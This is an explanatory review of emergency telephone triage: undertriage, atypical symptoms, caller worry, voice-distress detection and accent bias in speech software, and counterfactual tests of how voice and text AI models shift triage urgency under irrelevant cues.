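Of the 327 potentially undertriaged calls in Copenhagen, 24% involved digestive illnesses, 19% circulatory illnesses and 15% respiratory illnesses. Gamst-Jensen and colleagues consider these illnesses over-represented, but they don't report how common they were among other callers. In England, fever, cough and abdominal pain were the most common complaints among the undertriaged patients whom emergency departments ranked as very urgent. Together, these complaints accounted for only about 35% of those patients, and they were also common among everyone who went to hospital after calling. More than a third of the undertriaged patients were children under five.

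The recordings are more informative than the diagnoses. Gamst-Jensen and colleagues listened to 31 calls about 19 of the patients and found that many callers had described "non-normative" symptoms, which don't match the textbook picture of an illness.

An elderly woman rang about severe abdominal pain, which she compared to her past kidney stones. Her breathing was audibly affected. The call handler suggested two paracetamol tablets and some rest, and said "it is probably just a stomach infection". When she later called for an ambulance, the emergency line triaged her as having chest pain. The researchers say the call handler fixed on one explanation and stopped looking for others. The woman's comparison may have made this easier, since kidney stones also suggest an abdominal problem.

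Other callers played down alarming symptoms by offering harmless explanations. A middle-aged man with severe abdominal pain wondered whether "maybe I'm just constipated or I have eaten too much", and went into hospital with a gallstone. A young man with uncontrollable jerking said it had felt like the start of a sinus problem but kept getting worse.

Some people could not give a clear account. One woman had a severe headache and impaired speech from an earlier brain injury, so the call handler struggled to get her medical history. She turned down an offer to be seen at the hospital, then rang for an ambulance half an hour later. A daughter who called about her father's pain had heard about it from her mother and couldn't put him on the phone because she was not with him. In the Tokyo study, patients with dementia or a past stroke had about twice the odds of undertriage after adjustment for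 age and other illnesses. Inokuchi and colleagues suggest that such patients may be unable to report their symptoms well.

Poor communication by staff was only part of the problem in Copenhagen. One call handler told a caller they would not be believed if they rang back in ten minutes to report a temperature of 40°C. But 21 of the 31 calls reached an acceptable score for communication quality, so a polite and well-organised conversation can still end with the wrong conclusion.

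The researchers listened only to calls they knew had gone wrong, so these findings don't establish how much unusual descriptions raise the risk of undertriage. Many callers whom the helpline triaged correctly may have been just as vague.

The Belgian audit allows a partial comparison because its operators have a protocol called "unwell for no clear reason", for complaints that fit nowhere else. The researchers judged that operators had undertriaged 17 of 164 such calls (10%), compared with 11% of calls under specific protocols. This is some evidence against the idea that vague calls are always riskier. But the researchers thought that the operator had missed a keyword in 51 of the 164 calls (31%), so some of these calls were less vague than the protocol's name suggests.

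Callers who describe their problem unclearly can be at high risk. Ibsen, Lindskou and colleagues (2021), in *Which symptoms pose the highest risk in patients calling for an ambulance?*, studied emergency calls in northern Denmark. Among patients whose main reason for calling was recorded as "unclear problem", 3.2% died on the same day or the next, compared with 0.7% for "chest pain". The gap remained after adjustment for age and sex. Many people with minor illnesses call about chest pain, which lowers its death rate, but a system that moved unclear calls down the queue would still delay help for a high-risk group.

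### Heart attacks that don't sound like heart attacks

Heart attacks show the effect of an unusual presentation most clearly, because the diagnosis is a reference standard that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the call. Møller, Rytgaard and colleagues (2022), in *Hypothetical interventions on emergency ambulance and prehospital acetylsalicylic acid administration*, identified 5,418 calls to Copenhagen's helpline and emergency number about people who went into hospital with a heart attack within 24 hours.

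| Main symptom recorded by the call handler | Calls | Received an emergency ambulance | Did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest pain | 4,109 | 3,689 (90%) | 420 |
| Something else | 1,309 | 525 (40%) | 784 |

Calls without recorded chest pain made up a quarter of the total, but about two-thirds of the calls for heart attacks that did not get an emergency ambulance. Patients without recorded chest pain were older than those with it, and 44% were women, compared with 31%. They were also more likely to have rung the non-emergency helpline.

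The call handler chose which symptom to record, and that could exaggerate the gap. If a caller mentioned both stomach pain and a tight chest, a call handler who suspected a stomach bug might have recorded the stomach pain and sent no ambulance, so the same misjudgement would have shaped both the record and the decision. Breathlessness appears to cause similar difficulties in the Netherlands. Spek, Dobbe and colleagues (2024) found in *Impact of COVID-19 pandemic on the accuracy of telephone triage* that triage there caught 81% of life-threatening events in callers with chest discomfort and 63% in those with shortness of breath.

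Faster ambulances may not have saved many of these patients. Møller and colleagues estimated the effect of sending an emergency ambulance to every patient without chest pain, and found no association with better survival. The patients without chest pain were sicker to begin with, and an ambulance helps less if its crew doesn't suspect a heart attack either. Crews gave aspirin to 73% of eligible patients with chest pain, but 37% of those without it.

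In *Missed Acute Coronary Syndrome During Telephone Triage at Out-of-Hours Primary Care*, Erkelens, Rutten and colleagues compared the 15 missed cases in the Dutch recordings with similar calls that did not end in disaster. They matched each missed patient by age and sex with eight other callers who had chest discomfort or similar symptoms. Five of the missed patients had a heart attack and ten died suddenly from a heart problem. Where the location of the pain was known, it was outside the usual area of the chest (for example, in the upper back, shoulder or upper abdomen) in 7 of 11 missed patients and 22 of 89 comparison patients. The missed patients were also less likely to be taking heart medication (38% compared with 64%), so their history gave less reason for suspicion.

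With so few cases and so many comparisons, either difference could be partly due to chance. Erkelens and colleagues also doubt that the differences would help prevent future missed heart attacks. Pain outside the usual area is less likely to come from the heart, so a nurse who gives it a lower urgency will usually be right. Most people don't take heart medication, so treating everyone with chest discomfort and no prescription as a possible emergency would overwhelm the service.

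Formal risk scores have not solved the problem so far. In *Marburg Heart Score and INTERCHEST score for telephone triage*, Manten, Melessen and colleagues (2026) tested two of them on callers with chest pain in Alkmaar, the Netherlands. Neither did better than the existing triage protocol, and both missed more cases.

The nurses seem to have found the missed calls difficult. They consulted the supervising GP in 13 of the 15, compared with about half of the other calls, and in six the GP took over the conversation. Only five of the 15 patients received a high urgency level, against three-quarters of the comparison group.

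## Worry and voice as signs of urgency

Callers with atypical symptoms may still know that something is wrong. A phone service can ask them how worried they are, or use software to estimate it from their voices. Researchers have tested asking callers on thousands of real calls, while much of the evidence on voice analysis comes from laboratories and recordings.

### Asking callers how worried they are

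In one Danish study of 200 calls, call handlers invited fewer than 2% of callers to express their emotional state. For 17 days in early 2017, Copenhagen's medical helpline used a recorded message to ask people waiting in the phone queue to rate their degree-of-worry from 1 (minimal) to 5 (maximum). Gamst-Jensen, Christensen and colleagues (2020), in *Self-rated worry is associated with hospital admission in out-of-hours telephone triage*, matched 11,338 of these ratings to hospital records. Within 48 hours of the call, 581 of the patients (5.1%) had gone into hospital and stayed at least a day.

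The odds of admission were 6.1 times as high for callers with maximum worry as for those with minimal worry. After adjustment for age, sex, other illnesses, the reason for calling and whether the caller was the patient, the odds ratio fell to 3.1. A service that already knows a patient's age and history would therefore learn less from the worry rating than the unadjusted ratio suggests.

A sign with a high odds ratio can still have poor sensitivity. Only 170 of the 581 people admitted had a rating of 5, so a rule that flagged only those callers would miss the other 411 (71%). The table also shows two lower cut-offs, with admissions estimated from the study's odds ratios.

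| Ratings flagged | Callers flagged | Admissions among them | Share of all admissions | Share of flagged callers admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,500 | 170 | 29% | 11% |
| 4 or 5 | 3,783 | about 375 | 64% | 10% |
| 3, 4 or 5 | 7,871 | about 520 | 90% | 7% |

Catching nine in ten admissions would require flagging more than two-thirds of callers. Gamst-Jensen and colleagues did not calculate sensitivity themselves, and they say they can't conclude that the rating would make triage more precise. Two-thirds of callers also declined to take part.

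Admission is a flawed reference standard here too. It leaves out patients treated in hospital and sent home within a day. Patients who show their worry may also be more likely to be admitted, in which case the worry rating would predict admission partly because worry influences staff.

The timing of the question matters for a similar reason. In *Video triage in calls concerning children with fever*, Gren, Hasselager and colleagues (2023) asked parents after the call how worried they had been before it and how worried they were now. Children whose parents reported high worry before the call had about twice the odds of a hospital assessment within 48 hours, compared with children whose parents reported low worry. For worry after the call, the odds were 12 times as high. But by then the parents knew what the nurse had decided, and being told that their child needed to go to hospital would have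 given them good reason to worry. A model trained on ratings from the end of the call would largely be learning to predict the nurse's decision.

### Worried parents with a foreign accent

In *How parents express their worry in calls to a medical helpline*, Gren, Pedersen and colleagues (2022) looked separately at the 2,857 children aged 11 or under in the 2017 data, leaving out injuries. The odds of spending a day or more in hospital were 3.3 times as high for children of parents with high worry as for children of parents with low worry.

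| Parent's worry | Children | In hospital for a day or more | Of those, first advised by phone only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (1 or 2) | 931 | 9 | 5 |
| Medium (3) | 1,175 | 22 | 5 |
| High (4 or 5) | 751 | 24 | 3 |

Call handlers had at first advised keeping 13 of the 55 hospitalised children at home, and the parents of ten of those children had reported low or medium worry. Parents with low worry seemed to call earlier in the illness, so some of this advice may have been reasonable at the time.

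The researchers also listened to 54 of the 55 calls. Five of the parents spoke with a foreign accent, and four of them had rated their worry as high. Call handlers interrupted or ignored these five parents more often than other parents, and asked them fewer questions about things like fluid intake, a stiff neck or a rash. One call handler kept interrupting a father who was trying to explain that his son had asthma, a wheeze and a temperature of 39.7°C, although the researchers noted that the father's speech was "quite understandable".

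Five calls are far too few to show how common this is, but they suggest that the rating could be useful, because a number on a screen doesn't convey the caller's accent. Parents who were health professionals reported vital symptoms efficiently and had shorter calls, yet all but one of them gave only a medium rating for a child ill enough to need a hospital bed.

### Putting the rating on the screen

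In a randomised trial at the helpline during the same 17 days, some call handlers were shown the caller's worry rating. Gamst-Jensen, Christensen and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of caller's degree-of-worry on triage response*, randomly assigned 11,413 calls to have the rating shown or hidden. They expected call handlers who saw it to send fewer people for a face-to-face consultation. The shares were 53.6% with the rating and 52.5% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

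In spot checks, 82–100% of staff on duty knew about the trial and where to find the rating, but interviews with 13 call handlers suggest they seldom used it. Some overlooked it on a crowded screen, and some did not trust callers' ratings. Others believed they could already hear how worried a caller was.

The trial therefore provides little evidence about what would happen if staff or software acted on the rating. Opposite changes could also have cancelled out in the overall share, for example if call handlers sent in more callers who rated their worry 5 and fewer who rated it 1. Extra information on a dispatcher's screen may generally have little effect. Software alerts for cardiac arrest later made no clear difference to Copenhagen's dispatchers either.

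Staff do seem to respond to worry that they notice themselves. In the study of feverish children, nurses were supposed to alternate between ordinary calls and video, but they used video more often for worried parents and for children with worse symptoms.

### Pitch, loudness and unsteadiness

Software meant to detect distress in a voice has to rely on measurable features of the sound. The most studied is fundamental frequency, the number of times the vocal folds vibrate each second, which listeners hear as pitch. Stress can raise this frequency by tightening the muscles of the larynx. Other candidates are loudness, how much the pitch varies, and jitter, the tiny irregularities from one vibration to the next.

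*Measuring negative emotions and stress through acoustic correlates in speech*, a 2025 review, found that average pitch rose under stress in 15 of 19 studies. Only a few studies had measured loudness. The pitch count may be misleading, because studies that found no effect may have gone unpublished. *The Fundamental Frequency of Voice as a Potential Stress Biomarker* (de Lacerda Veiga, Almeida and colleagues, 2025) pooled ten studies of 583 people and found that pitch rose by 0.55 standard deviations under stress. Correcting for studies that seemed to be missing reduced the estimate to 0.17, which was no longer statistically significant.

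If pitch follows a bell curve, a difference of 0.55 means that a randomly chosen stressed speaker has a higher voice than a randomly chosen unstressed speaker about 65% of the time. With a difference of 0.17, this falls to about 55%, where chance alone would give 50%.

The rise was statistically significant in women but not in men, probably because there were few men, as the two estimates were almost equal (0.71 and 0.68). Participants were mostly young adults put under stress by tasks such as mental arithmetic and mock interviews. Someone whose father has just collapsed may react more strongly. But in *Voice as objective biomarker of stress*, average pitch did not track cortisol, a stress hormone, and jitter varied too much between the sexes and between individuals to be reliable.

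Some people in danger speak in a flat voice. *Acoustic and Machine Learning Methods for Speech-Based Suicide Risk Assessment* (Marie, Machart and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 33 studies, most of them small. Several found monotonous or breathy speech in people at risk of suicide. In some studies, women at risk had lower-pitched voices than other women. A detector that treats high pitch as urgent would move these women down the queue.

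Modern systems usually learn their own features from recordings, but real calls are hard for them too. In *End-to-End Speech Emotion Recognition*, Deschamps-Berger, Lamel and Devillers (2021) trained and tested the same type of model on two collections, one of ten professional actors improvising in English and the other of calls to a French medical emergency centre. With four emotions to choose from, the model averaged 63% on the actors and 45.6% on the real callers, compared with the 25% that guessing would give.

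The acting is only one possible reason for the drop. The collections also differed in language and in the emotions included, and the real clips were shorter, at 1.7 seconds on average compared with 4.4. When the model only had to distinguish anger from neutral speech, the scores were closer, at 81.1% and 76.9%. Real callers also vary more. *Multiscale Contextual Learning for Speech Emotion Recognition in Emergency Call Center Conversations* (2023), which uses the same French recordings, mentions regional and foreign accents, colds, and voices altered by alcohol or medication.

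Even the 45.6% figure leaves out many of the calmest callers. Deschamps-Berger and colleagues dropped 322 of their 807 callers (40%), whose speech the annotators had labelled as entirely neutral. These people had called a medical emergency centre, yet a perfect emotion detector would have detected no emotion in their speech.

### Calm callers and cardiac arrest

Every cardiac arrest is an emergency, so calls about cardiac arrest are a strong test of whether a caller's distress signals urgency. In *Is dispatcher-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation affected by a bystander's emotional stress state* (Tuffley, Folke and colleagues, 2023), trained listeners rated 655 such calls from the Copenhagen region and judged that 444 callers (68%) were not emotionally stressed.

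A third of those calm callers were health professionals. Excluding all professionals, 59% of callers were still calm, and relatives were split almost evenly, with 180 calm and 181 stressed. The listeners also counted callers as stressed if they said they were afraid for the patient, so software that used only the sound of the voice might have flagged fewer callers. The median age of patients was 78 for calm callers and 68.5 for stressed callers, so a queue ranked by callers' distress would tend to put younger patients first.

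The true share of calm callers may be higher than 68%, because the study included only arrests that the dispatcher recognised. *Features of Emergency Medical System calls*, a systematic review, cites research in which dispatchers recognised cardiac arrest most often when callers were hysterical or shouting, and a finding that a calm caller can falsely reassure the dispatcher. Distress is therefore some evidence of urgency, but most callers in the arrest study didn't express it.

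### Speech recognition and accents

Triage based on what people say rather than how they sound depends on transcription software, whose accuracy varies with the speaker. The usual measure is the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words per 100 spoken. *TRIDENT* (Galbraith, Sutherland and Morgan, 2025) cites a study of five commercial systems that averaged 35 errors per 100 words for Black speakers and 19 for White speakers. It also cites an error rate of 89% for Jamaican Patois with Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model. Further training on Patois reduced that rate to 30%.

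*TriageSim* (2026) tested a version of Whisper on artificial triage conversations. The error rate was 5.7% for nurses and 16.0% for patients, whose speech included more hesitations and accents. The rate was 19.4% for Middle Eastern accents, 16.7% for Indian, 14.2% for Australian and 13.2% for Chinese. The voices were synthetic, so the order might differ for real accents.

An average error rate doesn't show which words the software got wrong. Transcribing "he isn't breathing" as "he is breathing" counts as one error, the same as misspelling a street name. *Voice Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that when speakers mix languages in clinical conversations, software can get many of the important words wrong even if its overall error rate looks acceptable.

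### How TRIDENT would rank calls

Galbraith and colleagues designed TRIDENT for Caribbean emergency services, where a hurricane can produce more calls than dispatchers can answer. Callers in the queue would describe their problem for 15 to 30 seconds. Software would analyse the recording and reorder the queue, and a dispatcher would then triage each caller in the usual way. Nobody has validated TRIDENT on real emergency calls, which Galbraith and colleagues call its most critical limitation.

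Some researchers propose treating failed transcription as a sign of urgency. They argue that Caribbean speakers under stress may shift from standard English towards creole, which speech recognition handles badly. An unclear transcript combined with a distressed voice could then indicate that the caller is in a crisis, although a bad line and a naturally high voice could produce the same combination.

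The distress score, D, runs from 0 to 1:

D = 0.30P + 0.35V + 0.20E + 0.15J

P stands for raised pitch, V for variation in pitch, E for loudness and J for jitter. Each also runs from 0 to 1, and a total above 0.5 counts as high distress. To calculate P, the software subtracts a baseline from the caller's average pitch and divides the result by a range. The baseline is 120 Hz for men and 200 Hz for women, and the range is 80 Hz for men and 100 Hz for women.

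The software has to guess the caller's sex, and it assumes a man if the pitch in the first three seconds is below 165 Hz. This method fails for a man who is already distressed when the recording starts. In the invented example below, two men have the same average pitch, and their other three measurements are identical and add 0.30 to the score.

| | Calm at first | Distressed from the start |
|---|---|---|
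| Pitch in the first three seconds | 130 Hz | 200 Hz |
| Sex the software assumes | Male | Female |
| Average pitch | 200 Hz | 200 Hz |
| Pitch score (P) | (200 − 120) / 80 = 1 | (200 − 200) / 100 = 0 |
| Distress score (D) | 0.60 (high) | 0.30 (low) |

The figure of 200 Hz is realistic. To support their use of pitch, Galbraith and colleagues cite research on emergency recordings in which pitch rose from 123.9 to 200.1 Hz when lives were in danger. A man who began his call at 200.1 Hz would have a pitch score of 0.001. The design also sends extremely distressed callers straight to the front, but only if they score above 0.8, and a caller with no points for pitch can score at most 0.70.

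Galbraith and colleagues acknowledge that some bias between the sexes may remain, and suggest instead measuring how much a caller's pitch changes during the call. That would help people with unusually high or low voices, but not someone who is panicking from the first word, because the recording contains no calm speech for comparison.

Position in the queue depends on the distress score, the clarity of the transcript and a separate content score. Q1 is the most urgent level, and the design never assigns Q4.

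| What the software makes of the words | Distressed voice | Calm voice |
|---|---|---|
| Clear transcript, urgent content | Q1 | Q2 |
| Clear transcript, no urgent content | Q3 | Q5, routine |
| Unclear transcript, urgent fragments | Q1 | Q2 |
| Unclear transcript, no urgent content | Q1 | Q5, check audio |

The content score is meant to protect calm callers, such as a firefighter who reports a disaster in a level voice. A language model reads the transcript and classifies the hazard, the threat to life, whether anyone is especially vulnerable, how many people are affected and whether the situation is getting worse. A fixed formula turns these classifications into a score, and 50 or more counts as urgent. In one of the design's examples, "Pickney dem trap inna di fire" (children trapped in a fire) scores 80. That caller would be in Q2 however calm they sounded, and a dispatcher should respond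 within one or two minutes.

This protection works only if the words sound urgent. A man having a heart attack might calmly describe discomfort in his upper abdomen. The type of hazard adds at most 30 points, the weight for violent crime, and one affected person adds 5. If the language model identifies a potential threat to life, that adds 15, so he reaches 50 only if medical problems carry the maximum weight. If the model identifies no threat, he scores at most 35 and goes into the routine queue.

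It also works only if the software can make out the words. The bottom row of the table puts a calm caller whose accent the software can't transcribe in the ordinary queue, with a note to check the audio. Elsewhere, the design sends transcripts with very low confidence to immediate human review, which seems to contradict the table. Following the table would be worse for the Caribbean callers the design is supposed to help.

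### Audio models that hear the caller directly

Newer models take in the sound itself, so the voice can affect a decision without any explicit distress score. A caller's voice can sway human dispatchers too. In *Emergency medical triage decisions are swayed by computer-manipulated cues of physical dominance* (2016), Boidron, Boudenia and colleagues had 34 French emergency physicians and 50 operators without medical training take a simulated call from a father whose two-year-old had just had a fever-related convulsion. The child seemed well again and did not need an emergency ambulance. A computer made the father's recorded voice slightly deeper or higher. Physicians sent a high-priority vehicle for 88% of the deeper voices and 41% of the higher ones. Among the operators, the figures were 29% and 25%, a difference that could be due to chance.

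About 17 physicians heard each version, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Its direction is still a problem for software, because a model trained on these physicians' decisions might learn that a deep voice means urgency, whereas stress detectors are designed to detect a high one.

*MedVoiceBias* (Tam and Chen, 2025) ran a similar test on six audio language models that are now old. It converted 170 written cases into speech using 36 synthetic voices and asked each model whether the patient needed surgery. Switching from text to audio changed the answers significantly in four of the six models, but in different directions. GPT-4o mini recommended surgery in 26.5% of cases as text and 5.3% as audio, while DeSTA2.5 rose from 53.9% to 88.8%.

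The speaker's apparent age also affected the models' recommendations. One model recommended surgery for 85.3% of young voices and 73.5% of old ones. When Tam and Chen told the models to work out a diagnosis first, the differences between male and female voices disappeared, but five of the six models still responded differently to young and old voices.

Some of the age effect may come from misrecognised words. Speech-recognition software made errors in 8.9% of the words in old voices and 6.1% in young ones. When Tam and Chen gave the models automatic transcripts with an error rate of about 6%, three models' recommendations differed significantly from those based on the original text. Emotion had little effect on most models, but most could hardly recognise it, so models that recognised distress might still respond to it.

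Some recent models can detect distress in a caller's voice but fail to act on it. Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou (2026), in *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen*, tested four voice systems from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In one scenario, the system acted as a 911 dispatcher calling back after a dropped call, and the caller cried while insisting that nothing was wrong. All four systems ended the call in all five runs. When the researchers played the caller's opening words and asked whether the speaker sounded distressed, three of the four could reliably tell crying from calm speech.

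Prompting the systems to pay attention to how the caller sounded hardly helped. They kept the line open in only one of 40 further runs. The voices were synthetic and the runs covered a single emergency scenario, but a developer who wants distress to count should probably make that a fixed rule instead of relying on a prompt.

The label a model gives a caller's tone may also be a poor guide to whether that tone affected its answer. *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It* (2026) describes a case in which a model labelled a neutral and a frustrated recording of the same exam question as neutral, yet gave a different answer to each. One changed answer could be chance, but asking a model whether a caller sounded upset still isn't enough to show that the voice had no effect.

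Whether a model advises medical care can depend more on the product it runs in than on whether the user speaks or types. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Not the Same Protector*, gave versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok the same account of an injury from a fight, either typed or spoken. Through the text interface, every model advised medical care in 30 of 30 replies. Through the voice interface, Claude and Gemini each did so in 25, GPT in 21 and Grok in 10. When the researchers sent the recordings through the developer interface instead of the consumer apps (for Claude, a transcript with acoustic measurements), all four models gave the advice every time.

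So speech alone didn't cause the drop in advice. Spoken replies were mostly shorter than written ones, but GPT's were about the same length and still left out the advice more often. The apps and the developer interface ran different versions of the models. The researchers used only one case and didn't count an open question such as "do you need to see a doctor?" as advice. None of these studies of AI models varied a caller's voice and measured the triage level, so the size of that effect is unknown.

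### Using voice only to escalate

One cautious policy is to raise a caller's priority for a distressed voice or a high worry rating, but never lower it for calmness. The argument is strong for voice, because a calm voice is weak evidence that a patient can wait. Most callers reporting a cardiac arrest sounded calm, and software is still unreliable at judging emotion in real calls.

Stated worry is a harder case, because callers who report little worry are less likely to be admitted. About 1.8% of the Copenhagen callers who rated their worry 1 or 2 were later admitted, compared with 5.1% of all callers. A service could shorten its urgent queue by ranking those 3,469 people lower. But they accounted for about 60 of the 581 admissions, and call handlers had already kept five of the nine seriously ill children in that range at home. The case for ignoring low ratings therefore depends on how much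 worse it is to miss an emergency, which could kill someone, than to give an unnecessary appointment, which wastes some staff time.

Of the 751 children whose parents reported high worry, 410 did not go to hospital within 48 hours. Calling them all in would have meant roughly 400 extra assessments to reach three seriously ill children sooner, and would not have helped the ten other seriously ill children whom call handlers first kept at home.

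A smaller response makes more sense, such as another question about breathing or a nurse listening to the recording. Spending two extra minutes on each of the 1,500 most worried callers in the Copenhagen study would have taken about 50 hours of staff time over 17 days. A service could also offer the extra check to callers with unclear transcripts, whether or not they sound distressed.

In a single queue, moving some callers up moves others down. Suppose 100 people are waiting for ten dispatchers who spend four minutes on each call. If software moves 13 distressed callers from the back to the front, everyone else waits about five minutes longer. As in the earlier example of two groups, that delay falls mostly on people who are less likely to sound distressed.

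A service can limit the harm by using voice only to order callers whose words seem equally urgent. TRIDENT gives voice more weight and puts a distressed caller whom the software can't understand into Q1, ahead of a calm caller who has clearly said that children are trapped in a fire.

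## How wording changes a language model's triage

A language model that sorts typed messages or triage notes cannot hear the patient, but details unrelated to how ill the patient is can still affect its decisions. Evaluators check for this with a counterfactual test, in which they change one detail that should not affect urgency and see whether the triage decision changes. The studies that showed clinicians the same case with different photographs or actors used the same method. Models are easier to test than clinicians because evaluators can run the same case hundreds of times without earlier runs affecting later ones.

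### One headache, seven patients

Wong (2026), in *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage*, tested three models on one case, a patient with a persistent headache, blurred vision, morning nausea and visual disturbances. Six versions described a man or a woman aged 25, 38 or 65, and a seventh left out the patient's sex. Wong ran each version 30 times on each model and counted how often the model sent the patient to an emergency room.

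| Model | Young women sent to an emergency room | Men of the same age |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 23.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.7% | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.7% | 66.7% |

The repeated runs matter because language models usually choose their words partly at random. If a model sent this patient to the emergency room in half of all runs, regardless of sex, one run for the man and one for the woman would disagree half the time. An evaluator could mistake that difference for bias. A single pair can also miss a real effect. At Gemini's rates, about three pairs in four would show no difference.

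If sex made no difference, 30 runs per version would produce a gap as large as Gemini's about once in 100 tests, and one as large as Claude's almost never. Wong reports a probability below one in 1,000 for all three models, which would fit if the percentages combine the two younger age groups. Each run should also start a new conversation. *Same Facts, Different Updates* tested the effect of one extra sentence with and without the model's earlier answer in the conversation, and reports that including or omitting that answer affects how models behave.

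More runs can't show whether the same gap would appear with other symptoms. For that, evaluators need more cases.

Sex is still relevant here, because idiopathic intracranial hypertension, a rise in pressure around the brain with no known cause, is linked to women of childbearing age. The models mostly diagnosed this condition in young women, while for men they kept a tumour or other growth on the list of possible causes. The gap disappeared at 65, as would be expected if these different diagnoses explained it.

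A small difference in risk can produce a large difference in decisions. Suppose 5% of men and 3% of women with these symptoms have a growth. A model that sends everyone with a risk above 4% to the emergency room would send all the men and none of the women. Wong's models rated the symptoms as similarly severe for both sexes, at 7 to 9 out of 10, but still sent most of the young women to an ordinary appointment. The more likely diagnosis can itself damage a patient's sight, and it doesn't rule out the more dangerous one.

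Wong recommends judging urgency separately from the probability of each diagnosis. Separating them completely would go too far, because men with chest pain are more likely than women to be having a heart attack. A developer could instead tell the model to base urgency on the most dangerous cause it cannot reasonably rule out.

### Adding a label and changing a label

Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, tested ten open models on the records of 352 children's visits to an emergency department. Each model first chose an ESI level from the clinical details alone. The researchers then added one line of context, such as the child's language or housing, and asked again. The prompt included an instruction to ignore such context.

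The researchers removed most of the randomness by making each model give its most likely answer every time. Seven of the ten models then gave identical answers in five repeat runs. The researchers dropped one of the other three, MedGemma-4B-PT, which gave the same triage level in all five runs for fewer than 4% of the cases.

The table shows how often an added line changed the triage level for Qwen2.5-7B, a small general model, and for a version the researchers had trained further on triage cases.

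| Line added | Original model: less urgent, more urgent | Trained version: less urgent, more urgent |
|---|---|---|
| English-speaking | 14.2%, 4.8% | 4.5%, 1.7% |
| Needs an interpreter | 8.8%, 17.0% | 3.7%, 1.7% |
| White | 8.8%, 7.1% | 3.4%, 1.4% |
| Non-Hispanic Black | 10.5%, 8.5% | 2.6%, 1.7% |
| Stable housing | 18.2%, 0.6% | 3.4%, 1.1% |
| Unstable housing or homeless | 2.6%, 15.6% | 1.4%, 2.8% |

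Adding "non-Hispanic Black" to the prompt changed the original model's triage level in 19% of cases, and adding "White" changed it in 16%. Both labels moved cases in both directions, with a net shift towards a less urgent level of 2.0 percentage points for Black children and 1.7 for White children. Because the two labels had similar effects, most of the 19% seems to be a reaction to an extra line in the prompt, whatever its content, rather than racial bias.

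When the line about stable housing changed the triage level, it almost always made the child less urgent, while the line about unstable housing usually made the child more urgent. Each line changed the level in 18–19% of cases, so a total count of changes would not show this difference. An evaluator needs to compare the two labels with each other and record the direction of each change.

Aljohani and colleagues call a move to a less urgent level an undertriage shift. They measure the shift from the model's own first answer, which could have been too urgent.

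Larger models and medically trained models weren't reliably more consistent. GPT-OSS-120B kept its original triage level in 47% of tests that added a child's race or language. MedGemma-27B-Text-IT, a medical model, kept its original level in 28% and changed it by more than one level in 55%.

A model that put every child at level 3 would pass all these tests, so Aljohani and colleagues also added facts that should raise urgency. When they added that the child was having a seizure, the trained version chose a more urgent level every time, and the original did so in 86% of cases. For new confusion, the figures were 89% and 78%. The trained version had learned to respond less to social details without ignoring new information altogether. But it learned partly from levels nurses had assigned, so it could still have picked up their habits in ways these added lines would not reveal.

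A patient's race can also shift a model's urgency ratings in the opposite direction from those of the nurses in the hospital studies. SmarterArticles' *Medical AI Passed the Audit* (2026) describes an experiment with 20 teams of AI agents, built from five open models and four ways of arranging their discussions. The teams assessed cases from 120 real emergency visits, each in several versions that differed only in the word for the patient's race. In 57 of 60 runs, the teams rated the version with "Black" as more urgent, and in the other three there was no difference.

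### Details that carry medical information

Some background details, unlike insurance and neighbourhood income, are real evidence of how ill a patient may be. Zhang (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables*, tested 32 details on GPT-4o-mini, an old model, using 220 emergency records from Boston. Each detail had a favourable and an unfavourable version, such as a steady office job and irregular night shifts. The average triage level differed significantly between the two versions for about three-quarters of the details. Some details shifted the level in the same direction in both versions, so the model seems to have reacted more to the topic than to the meaning of the sentence.

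Zhang tried to exclude anything that should affect the ESI level, but several sentences still contain medical information. The uninsured patient has delayed care because of the cost, so their illness may be more advanced. Another patient left hospital within the past two weeks. The Californian audit found that nurses were more likely to undertriage adults who had recently been in intensive care, so a model may be right to assign a more urgent level after a recent hospital stay.

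Some of the pairs also differ in more than one way. In the pair about transport, one patient recognised the symptoms promptly and came by private car, while the other came by ambulance after a delay. A difference in triage level could be due to the vehicle or the delay.

Arrival by ambulance can, on its own, lead a model to favor White patients even if it never sees their race. GPT-4o-mini treated ambulance arrival as a sign of greater urgency, and Zhang found that White patients were more likely than Black patients at the same ESI level to arrive that way. Suppose the model raises the urgency rating of one in five ambulance patients, and that 40% of White and 30% of Black patients come by ambulance. It would then raise the rating of 8% of White patients and 6% of Black patients.

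However, the Californian nurses were more likely to undertriage children who came by ambulance than other children. This suggests that arrival by ambulance is useful information and that the nurses gave it too little weight. Hiding it from a model might narrow the gap between groups but also make the model miss more emergencies.

Aljohani and colleagues excluded details such as advance notice from an ambulance crew and concerns about safety at home from their main averages. Advance notice made the original Qwen model choose a more urgent level in 28% of cases, and safety concerns did so in 33%. Further training cut both figures to about 4%, but that isn't clearly an improvement for a child who may be in danger at home.

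A nurse has some reason to be cautious when a patient needs an interpreter, because the history may be incomplete, even though the need itself isn't a sign of illness.

### Stigmatising entries in the record

Records of what later happened to patients can help show whether a change in priority was harmful. UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026) describes how a team led by Philip Jarrett used this approach with emergency records from Stanford Medicine and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. The team paired patients who looked about equally ill on arrival, but only one patient in each pair later deteriorated. It then asked three open-source models which patient was more likely to get worse and should go first.

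All three models picked the right patient well above chance when given only neutral clinical information. The researchers then added a detail to that patient's summary to see whether the model would switch to the other patient. Alexander (2026), in *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*, reports that they ran 221,556 comparisons with 18 kinds of detail.

Describing the patient as a frequent visitor to the emergency department caused harmful switches in every model and at both hospitals, in up to 9.4% of comparisons. A history of psychiatric emergencies did so in up to 9.5%. Race, language and insurance did not cause consistent harm.

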